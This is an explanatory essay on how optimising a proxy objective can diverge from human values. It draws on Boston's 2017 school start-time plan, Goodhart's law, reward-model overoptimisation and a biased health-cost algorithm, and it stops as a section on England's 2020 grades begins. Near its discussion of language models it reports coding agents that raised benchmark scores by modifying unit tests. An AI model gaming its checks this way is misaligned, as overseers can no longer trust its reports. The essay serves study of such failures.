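# When the optimal solution conflicts with human values, and how people can override it

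## What is the gap between an optimal solution and human values?

Mathematical optimisation methods search for the best solution to a problem among a very large number of candidates. Someone first defines "best" with a formula that scores every candidate, and an algorithm then looks for the candidate with the best score. Airlines, hospitals and school districts use these methods to make schedules that nobody could work out by hand. But the formula is only someone's attempt to state what matters, and the winning solution may look bad to the people who have to live with it. One well-documented case is from December 2017, when Boston's public schools tried to change their start times.

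### Boston's school start times

Boston staggers its school start times so that one bus can serve up to three schools in a morning. In 2017 most of the city's 125 public schools started at about 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, and these times mostly dated from 1990. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes serious problems with this timetable. About 74 percent of high-school students started before 8:00, and medical research links such early starts to depression, weaker grades and traffic accidents among teenagers. A third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00 p.m. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later.

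The three researchers, then at MIT, had won the district's 2017 contest for a better way to route its buses. Their algorithm covered the city with 530 buses, while staff working by hand had needed 650. The district cautiously took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year. It then applied the team's methods to the harder question of when each school should start.

Boston Magazine's *Civil Rights Groups Weigh-In on Boston School Start Time Changes* reported that on 6 December the School Committee, the district's governing board, voted unanimously for the new policy. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the Committee approved a set of criteria that all future start times should optimise. Families saw the actual times the following evening.

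The timetable did very well by those criteria. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. The district would save a further $12 million a year, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. But the change would be very disruptive. New times would apply at 84 percent of schools, according to the Boston.com explainer *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered*. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) counted 17 schools, most of them for younger children, that would open at least two hours earlier. For some families, the start time would move from 9:30 to 7:15. At the Mendell Elementary School, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10.

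Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, describes the reaction in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and about 80 parents, students and politicians testified against the schedule. Parents brought signs to the Committee's meeting that read "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets". The designers had tried to correct a timetable that favoured white and better-off families. But the city's NAACP chapter, the East Boston Ecumenical Community Council and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan, in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*.

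On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. In a letter to families, quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), he conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the bus routes. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reported that the district was in its third year of running the routing algorithm each summer, with staff adjusting the routes by hand during the year.

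### What the model optimised

A possible solution to Boston's problem was a complete timetable, with one start time for each school. The *objective function* is the formula that scores each possible solution and that the algorithm maximises or minimises. Boston's was a weighted sum of penalties, which the algorithm minimised:

total penalty = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Each P is a penalty for one of the district's aims. A high school that starts at 7:30 adds to one penalty, and an elementary school that ends at 4:10 adds to another. Other terms cover transport costs and schools with many special-education students. Some penalties apply to pairs of schools, because a bus can serve one school after another only if their times fit. Equity can also be a penalty, calculated as the squared difference between the average penalties of two groups of schools. The district was responsible for setting the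 weights, w, which express how much each aim matters relative to the others.

A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. In Boston, each school had to get exactly one start time from a permitted list, and large neighbouring high schools could not let out at the same time because the crowds might make nearby transit stops unsafe. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty but not a constraint. Michelle Wu, then president of the City Council, proposed a constraint in ordinary English when she wrote that no school should face a change of more than an hour from one year to the next.

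The *optimum* is the solution with the best score on the objective function among those that meet the constraints. Boston's problem is too large for anyone to be sure of having found the optimum. The team's method starts with a random timetable and re-optimises one or a few schools at a time, holding the rest fixed, until nothing improves. It then repeats the process from other random timetables and keeps the best result. More important, the optimum always depends on the weights in the objective function. Bertsimas and colleagues explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, and the scenario the district picked was labelled "Optimal". Different weights could have made a different timetable optimal, and no calculation could determine which weights were right.

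One term in the sum was itself a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that one optimises in place of the thing one cares about. To find out how many buses a timetable needed, the team would have had to route the whole city, and there were far too many timetables to do that for each one. The proxy instead scored how well pairs of bus trips fit together. A pair got the best score, −1, if a bus could begin the second trip as soon as it finished the first, and the score rose to 0 as the idle time grew. When the team optimised this quantity alone, schools bunched towards the middle of the morning, and the number of buses went up. The team fixed this by adding a second term that rewarded spreading out the start times. The problem was a small, harmless instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it.

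A *value gap* is the difference between what the objective function rewards and what the affected community values. The team could spot bunched start times by counting buses, but there is no similar check for a value gap. In Boston, the question of whether there was one came up only after the timetable was published and people had protested for two weeks.

### Was Boston a value gap?

Many bad outcomes have causes other than a gap between the optimal solution and human values. One is a prediction error, where the objective is right but a forecast is wrong. Boston's routing model treated driving times as fixed and known, so the team scheduled buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes before the bell to allow for traffic. If buses still arrive late, the district needs better traffic data and doesn't have to discuss values. Another cause is a software fault, where the program fails to compute what its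 designers specified and has to be repaired. Sometimes the system works and the change is fair, but the people who lose by it still object.

Real cases are not always easy to sort. *AI bus route fail* (2023) discusses JCPS, a Kentucky school district that hired a company to redraw its bus routes with artificial intelligence. The district went from 730 routes to 600 in one year, and reports called the result a "transportation disaster". The post blames the goal of cutting so many routes, which would have caused trouble no matter who drew the map, though the software may have underestimated how long the routes would take. Boston's routing team had found a way to cut almost exactly the same proportion of routes, 18 percent, but the Boston district made less than half of that cut in the first year.

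The protesters objected to school starting at 7:15. They did not dispute the new timetable's forecasts, so prediction error does not explain the revolt. Nobody learned whether the forecasts were accurate, because no bus ever ran on the timetable.

A software fault looks more plausible in the case of the Henderson School in Dorchester, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils, from kindergarten to twelfth grade. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, and it wanted high schools to start later. WBUR found that Henderson's start would nonetheless move from 8:30 to 7:15, although its families had overwhelmingly asked for a time between 8:00 and 8:30. The father of a three-year-old with a feeding tube told the station that getting her out of the house took almost two hours. Nobody seems to have explained the decision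 publicly, but it could have happened without a bug. Bertsimas and colleagues say that the model optimised a preference score for schools with many special-education students, which makes the children's needs one term in a weighted sum. Parents had heard a promise, which would correspond to a constraint in the model. If the district entered it as a penalty instead, savings elsewhere could outweigh it, and the software would have worked as designed.

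That leaves two readings of the case as a whole, and people close to it have held both.

On one reading, the objective function left out families' strong desire to keep the routines they had built around the old times. The model could have included this goal. The team's technical appendix lists "limiting change from the current bell times" among the aims they had explored with the district, with a penalty on any new time. The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, the first half of Goodman's essay, reports that administrators told the School Committee they had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but chose other goals instead.

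The district also set aside the most direct measure of what families wanted. Parents and staff had rated every start time from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of one to seven, and the team had combined their ratings into a score. Nearly every time had both supporters and critics at nearly every school, and even a slight rise in the score could require dozens more buses, so the district turned to broader aims. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), the slides it showed the Committee, quotes a parent who concluded that any choice would make the district "an equal opportunity offender". These were reasonable grounds for dropping the score but weaker grounds for ignoring the size of the change, because the survey question on those slides was about how people felt about particular hours, not how hard it would be for them to move to a new one.

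The same slides record that families wanted more care before and after school. The four main aims that came out of the consultation included savings on buses but not more care. A timetable that sends small children home at 1:55 moves a cost from the district to parents, who must pay for afternoon care. The objective function counted the district's costs but not the parents'.

The other reading is that the objective was sound and the better-off were defending an advantage. Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab reached a similar view in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. He had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan and celebrated when the district dropped it. Then the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all were white, though only about 15 percent of families in the school system are. The old timetable had treated white families well.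 Route Fifty reports that 10 percent of white students started before 8:00 under the old timetable, compared with 30 percent of black students. Families who gained from the new plan had little reason to protest, and Ito thinks most people would have judged it better overall if they had understood its purpose.

A photograph of one crowd is weak evidence about thousands of signatories. The civil-rights groups' objections are stronger evidence against this reading, because these groups had no white advantage to defend. They objected that parents of colour more often hold low-wage jobs with fixed hours, and can neither rearrange their day around a 1:55 dismissal nor pay for care. They still supported later high-school starts, both in their first statement and in another after the district had begun to retreat. That later statement, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’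 Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, asked for a version that disrupted students' after-school activities less.

So there was a value gap in Boston, and privileged families were probably also the loudest in objecting. The evidence does not show that the old timetable was better than the new one. Goodman suggests that the team could have re-run the model with more weight on stability and might have found a plan that more families accepted, but she adds that this would have meant less equity, because the times families wanted to keep were unequal to begin with. By 2019 the district had made no sweeping change, and teenagers had missed out on the later start times that almost everyone in the dispute said they supported.

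### Where gaps come from, and what people can do about them

A gap can arise because the objective has the *wrong target*: the algorithm optimises a proxy that no longer matches the goal, as when a better score for matching bus trips led to more buses. It can also arise from an *omitted value*, something people care about that the formula leaves out. The algorithm will sacrifice an omitted value for any gain, however small, in what the formula includes. In Boston, the formula omitted stability and the cost of afternoon care.

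The third source is a *disputed weighting of people*. Everyone may agree on the list of values and still disagree about how much each person's gains and losses should count. Goodman points out that "equity" in Boston could have meant an equal share of the unpopular early starts for every group, an equal share of the disruption, or start times that fit each group's needs. The district's analysis found that about 54 percent of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, the figure was 39 percent for white students and lower for the other groups. The civil-rights groups looked at elementary pupils alone and found that more than two-thirds of black and Latino children would start at the disfavoured times, before 8:00 or after 9:00. Both findings can be correct, because older students got many of the good times. Deciding which matters more requires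 weighing a teenager's sleep against a seven-year-old's afternoon and a parent's shift at work, and more computing power does not help with that judgment.

People have four kinds of response to a gap. *Steering* means changing the objective, the constraints or the choice among solutions before anyone makes the decision. Boston's officials steered when they set the weights and picked a scenario, though families had no way to try out the model themselves. (San Francisco's schools, working later with two of the same researchers, gave policymakers an interactive tool for this.)

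An *override* happens when a person with authority replaces the algorithm's recommendation in a particular case. Staff in Boston routinely do this when they adjust bus routes by hand. Overriding start times was much harder because schools share buses, so changing one school's start time disrupts the routes of others. The district's website offered unhappy families after-school programmes, explanatory letters for their employers and transfers to another school, but WBUR noted that it did not offer to readjust an individual school's schedule.

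*Contestation* is when a person affected by a decision challenges it and tries to have it reconsidered. A decision is contestable if there is a workable way to do this. Goodman observes that the district, in its contest, never asked for a tool that would let a family see how a change for their school would affect everyone else. Parents at Henderson could not appeal their school's 7:15 start time on its own, so they had to help defeat the whole timetable.

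The last response is to build *a system that accepts correction*. People can stop or change such a system without it working around them, and it hands a decision to a person when it should not act alone. Boston's model did not need this property because it produced a timetable that had no effect until officials adopted it.

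## Why does optimising a proxy move decisions away from what people value?

In Boston, the score for matching bus trips improved while the number of buses went up. An invented example shows how improving a proxy can make things worse. An office splits ten units of effort between speed, s, and quality, q. Its clients want both, and each extra unit of either is worth less to them than the one before, so the true value of the office's work is √s + √q. The manager can measure only speed, so the proxy is s.

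| Speed (the proxy) | Quality | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy and the true value rise together up to five units of speed, so a manager who checked with clients during that stretch would conclude that speed was a good measure. Each unit after that does more harm than the one before. At eight units the clients are back where they started, and at the proxy's optimum they have lost about a quarter of the value they had at the beginning. Moving the last unit of effort from quality to speed reduces the true value by six times as much as moving the first one raised it. This happens without any cheating or errors in the data, and even though clients do want speed, because effort is limited and a manager who looks only at the proxy has no reason to leave any of it on quality.

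In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an employer who pays for one measurable task draws effort away from the tasks nobody measures. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Sometimes the employer does better to pay a flat wage. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare designing an AI system to drafting a contract, since both turn a broad intention into rules that cannot capture all of it.

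### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the office story. In their model, the world has attributes that a person values. More of any attribute raises the person's utility but also uses up a shared resource, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum. The person cannot write down every attribute, so the proxy they give the optimiser includes only some of them. The optimiser then raises the proxy bit by bit for as long as it can.

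If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged. This is why quality in the office ends at zero rather than one or two.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a minimum may be tolerable, but their main theorem concerns cases where it is not. For any level of utility, however low, optimising a fixed proxy will eventually push utility below that level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the optimiser uses. The theorem requires that a large enough change to the world in any direction makes it either impossible or bad (formally, the set of feasible states with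 utility of at least u must be compact for every u). Returns that diminish all the way to zero are enough to meet this condition, provided that the attributes' benefits and costs simply add up. In the office, quality cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. Utility could fall further in an office that could also ruin work it had already delivered.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four numbers sum to no more than 100. The best possible result is five of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises a proxy containing only revenue and engagement quality ends with about seven of each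 and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. In simulations, the total rose at first, levelled off and then dropped below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy contained.

They propose two remedies. One is to hold the missing attributes fixed, so that any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. In the office example, this would mean keeping quality at eight. That prevents the loss, but speed cannot rise either, because all ten units are already in use. The remedy produces gains only where there is spare capacity, or where the proxy covers several attributes that the optimiser can trade against each other. It also requires the optimiser to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down, which they admit is hard.

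The other remedy is for a person to update the proxy at regular intervals. At each review, the proxy should consist of the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource. When the office has two units of speed and eight of quality, a little more speed adds twice as much utility as a little more quality, so speed is the right proxy. At five units of each, they add the same amount, and if speed rises further, the manager should switch to quality. A manager who reviews often enough will stop near the best split.

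This guarantee holds only if the optimiser does not waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of quality for a tiny gain in speed, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The optimiser must also change the world slowly compared with how often people review it, and must not stop them from changing its objective. If people use both remedies together, the process converges on the best possible state, provided the assumptions of both hold.

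### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in 1975 in work on monetary policy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for. A basketball coach who picks players by height could encounter all four.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest applicant is probably not the best player, and a team chosen by height will be worse than its average height suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which also uses the basketball example, describes this form as the easiest to beat. A coach who knows how loosely height predicts skill can allow for the error. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*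 objects that this is not really Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, because the coach still does better by choosing on height than by choosing at random.

*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. A coach could watch thousands of ordinary players without seeing any sign that extra height might stop helping. It also happened in the office example, where speed tracked true value between two and five units, but the relationship reversed beyond that.

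*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, the coach might give his players thick-soled shoes. Measured height and skill are correlated because both depend on real height, which the shoes do not change. In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) describe this form as one where the proxy and the goal are related but neither causes the other.

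*Adversarial* Goodhart happens when someone with different aims exploits the measure. If the players learn how the coach chooses, they may choose to wear thick soles. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the more familiar example of students who cheat in exams, which raises their marks without increasing their understanding.

The forms often occur together. But a planner optimising a bus timetable can usually worry less about the adversarial form than a school that sets exams, because a timetable has no equivalent of students trying to game the measure.

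### When the measure equals the goal plus an error

The office's proxy left out quality entirely. Many proxies don't omit anything so definite but measure the goal with some error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write this as

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. To optimise harder is to keep only the candidates with the highest M: the top tenth, then the top hundredth, and so on. What matters is how good those candidates are by G.

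The answer depends on the *tails* of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Human height has thin tails. Nobody has ever been twelve feet tall, so if two strangers have a combined height of thirteen feet, they are probably both tall. Wealth has heavy tails, and one person can own more than a million others combined. If two strangers have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

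The measure M is also a sum of two quantities, the goal and the error. When the error has thin tails, a very high M is most likely to come from a good candidate with some luck. When the error has heavy tails and the goal does not, a very high M almost always comes from one enormous error and is almost no guide to how good the candidate is. Suppose a planner compares timetables by estimated savings, and a misplaced decimal point makes one look a hundred times cheaper than it is. A planner who compares ten timetables probably won't come across the faulty one, but a planner who compares ten million will find it and rank it first.

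For thin tails, the usual mathematical case is the normal distribution. If goal and error are independent and normal, with averages of zero, the expected goal for a candidate with score M is

[variance of G / (variance of G + variance of ξ)] × M

If the error's variance is a quarter of the goal's, then on average 80 percent of any score, however extreme, reflects the goal, so more optimisation always helps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. The correlation between measure and goal weakens among the very top candidates, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it weakens extremely slowly.

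With heavy-tailed errors the result is the opposite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal among the top candidates returns to the average over all candidates. The planner's choice is then no better, on average, than a random pick.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated the effect of increasingly strict selection for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, using a measure with a heavy-tailed error so small that its overall correlation with the goal was above 0.9999. As selection became stricter, the average goal value among the selected options first rose, then dropped sharply towards 0.5, the average with no selection. They also give a rough limit on how strict selection should be under such errors. With a correlation of 0.9, it is risky to be more selective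 than the top 49 percent, and with 0.99, the top 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of about 0.99995, and few everyday measures come close to that.

In the models so far, an independent error can wipe out everything that optimisation gained, but it can't leave people worse off than when they started. Real errors are often related to the goal, and optimisation can then leave people worse off. For example, if the worst builders exaggerate most in their bids, the most impressive bid probably comes from a bad builder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case like this in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. Optimising the measure then makes the expected goal fall without limit. In a related example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany low values of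 the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in that example.

Thin tails do not guarantee safety either. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their benign result for normal distributions with any correlation between goal and error, but only where the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, each extra point on the measure M changes the expected goal by about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If the goal variance is 1, the error variance is 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so each point gained on the measure lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point, even without extreme errors.

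A proxy can also fail by misjudging how a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually shifted its user's tastes. The proxy underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Of 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the one that did best on the proxy scored 986 on the true goal, when another would have scored 56,539. The researchers call the example suggestive but not compelling, which seems right because they designed the simulation to have this flaw.

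### A geometric explanation, and when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. They represent each possible way of behaving as a point whose coordinates record how often the program takes each action in each situation. Together these points form a solid with flat walls. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and optimising it means finding the point farthest in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two such directions, and the angle between them measures how much they differ. If the angle is zero, both rank every way of behaving identically.

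A program that starts inside the solid can move straight in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the program hits a wall, which is a limit on what is possible, and can raise the proxy further only by sliding along it. Sliding may lower the true reward. Each further wall turns the path again, and the new direction may also raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

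Suppose the office's clients value each unit of effort on quality twice as much as each unit on speed, however many they already get, so that the true value is s + 2q. The office has ten units of effort and starts with two on speed, two on quality and six idle, for a true value of 6. The manager then puts the six idle units into speed, which raises the true value to 12. After that, more speed must come out of quality, and the true value falls to 10 by the time all ten units are on speed.

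Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. The optimiser stops when the proxy's rise per unit of distance travelled falls below sin θ times the proxy's length as a vector, where θ is an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. In the office, the proxy has length 1 and the true angle is 63 degrees, so the threshold for a manager who knew the angle would be 0.89. The proxy rises by 1 per unit of distance before the wall and by 0.71 along it, so the manager would stop at the wall and keep the value of 12.

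Someone has to supply θ, and they may get it wrong. A manager who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees (a sine of 0.64) would carry on to the end and get no protection. Caution can also lose value. If the clients actually cared twice as much about speed, a manager who allowed for 63 degrees would still stop at the wall, with a value of 18, when going on would have brought 20.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the program optimised the proxy harder. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but using it meant forgoing between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the world. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

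### Why a more capable optimiser can do worse

A stopping rule deliberately limits the optimiser. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that some such limit is necessary when an objective scores only outcomes and never changes. The paper compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. One moves its joints at random, falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is highly capable and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it rearranges the world into something nobody asked for.

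Their main theorem concerns how much a designer would have to tell a capable optimiser to keep the result above some safety threshold. The proxy must carry at least

D / p

bits of information about what the designer truly wants. Here p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The designer has to identify an acceptable outcome, and then many alternatives, because any given one may turn out to be unattainable.

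Whether this amount is impossibly large depends on the numbers. If the best outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the comparable figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must convey 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues get an impossibly large figure by assuming that acceptable outcomes are far rarer. For an AI system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of them.

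The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. People's preferences are far more regular. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which similar outcomes are grouped and each group has a single value. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but the groups remain independent of each other, so the proof does not cover a designer who can use examples from one kind of situation to learn about another.

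They pair this bleak result with a hopeful one, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited strength, does better than no information at all, provided the default ways of behaving are not all equally good. The office example followed the same pattern, with gains up to five units of speed and a loss by ten. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and strength exist, and a designer still has to find them.

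Some experimental evidence supports the link between capability and harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

### Language models and learned rewards

Developers of language models face this problem when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People judge a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgments, which may themselves differ from how good the answers are.

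Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. They treated a "gold standard" reward function as the truth and trained a proxy reward model to imitate it. As the language model optimised the proxy, its gold-standard score rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more training data made the fall gentler. They suggest that a reward model may learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be both long and good. The language model would then write longer answers that are no better.

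Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A language model could behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer to which the reward model mistakenly gives an enormous score. Its average score would rise sharply, even though its overall behaviour would hardly change and its answers would be no more useful than before.

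The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores in the larger model and found none large enough to exploit in this way. This is mildly reassuring about two small models from several years ago. It does not show that the training is safe, because the theorem that guarantees good results also requires errors to be independent of quality, and the researchers think real errors probably aren't.

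Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that their 2022 results might not hold for models that could deliberately manipulate the reward, which they believed their own models were too weak to do. By 2026, Marklund and colleagues could cite reports of coding agents that improved their benchmark results by modifying unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. They also note that most known cases of this kind have done little harm and that developers could typically fix the objective afterwards. Even so, a smooth curve measured on weaker models is a poor guide to when a stronger model will start modifying its tests.

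### When is a proxy harmless?

A proxy does no damage if it ranks the available options as people would, even if its numbers are wrong. An office whose speed and quality always rose together could safely measure speed alone. Proxies are also fairly safe while there is waste to remove. Boston's old bus routes were wasteful, so the routing algorithm could cut buses without taking much from families. But with school start times, a better hour for one school often meant a worse hour for another.

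Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions only partly fit ordinary planning. They assume that people always want more of each attribute, but no family wants its school to start as late as possible. Families in Boston wanted a particular hour, usually the one they already had. Losses in the theorem can be unlimited only if attributes can fall a very long way, whereas a timetable is restricted to a list of permitted hours and a legal school day. Such limits cap the harm only for the things they cover, and Boston had no limit on how far a school's start time could move in one year.

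The heavy-tail theorems describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strict, but a real planner has a finite list of options with finite errors. How strict selection must be before it causes harm varies widely. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations with a goal between 0 and 1, harm began somewhere within the top 1 percent of candidates. When the goal had a moderately heavy tail, harm did not begin until selection reached about the best one in four million, and when the goal's tail was heavier than the error's, it never began. A person comparing a few plans by hand may never select strictly enough to cause harm, while an algorithm can do so in seconds. An easy defence against this kind of error is to measure the winning plan again by a different method, as Boston's team did when it counted the buses.

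Ordinary proxies probably break the independence assumption more often than any other. When a hospital uses health costs as a proxy for need, the error is largest for patients who have trouble getting care, and those patients may need help most. Neither data on more patients nor a better algorithm would remove this kind of error.

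## Which real systems were given the wrong target, and what followed?

Health systems in the United States run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the people who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. It predicted patients' health costs accurately, but it steered help away from black patients because it used those costs as a proxy for medical need.

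### Health costs and health needs

Nobody can know in advance who will benefit from extra care, so health systems assume it will be the patients with the greatest needs. The tool's developer had to represent need with a number, and chose the total cost of a patient's care over the following year. This seemed sensible because insurance claims record costs precisely, sicker people usually cost more, and one purpose of the programmes is to save money.

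The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, the average was $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified for consideration, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests also showed worse diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure among black patients at any given score.

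The reason is that the health system spends about $1,800 less a year on a black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Some patients struggle to get to appointments even when they have insurance, and some distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. The software did not use race as an input, but any accurate forecast of costs will reproduce this difference in spending. A developer who tested only the forecasts would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the gap by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were, much as Boston's team had checked its proxy by counting buses.

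A simulation measured the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until the patients near the threshold were equally ill. This raised the black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers also trained three new versions of the software on the hospital's data, identical except for the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each version scored highest. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

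| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are black. It also finds almost as much of the avoidable cost, which matters because care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. So total cost was a doubtful target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

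Doctors had a chance to correct the scores. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who saw extra information and considered whether each would benefit from the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9 percent if those with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the doctors' effect, because the reported p-value for the difference is 0.83, so chance could easily explain it.

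The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing only the software's target, to an index that combined health and cost, cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

That was a trial, and the manufacturer planned to include the improvements in a later version. It is unclear how far the change spread. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues identify the tool as Optum's Impact Pro in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) and list it among systems still in use. They give its target as health costs but cite the 2019 study for this, so they do not show whether Optum had changed it. They also point out that hospital records under-represent people who avoid hospitals. A target based on recorded illnesses would therefore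 still miss some patients with undiagnosed illnesses.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Students would instead receive the grade "they would have been most likely to achieve", according to the executive summary of *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* by Ofqual, England's exams regulator.

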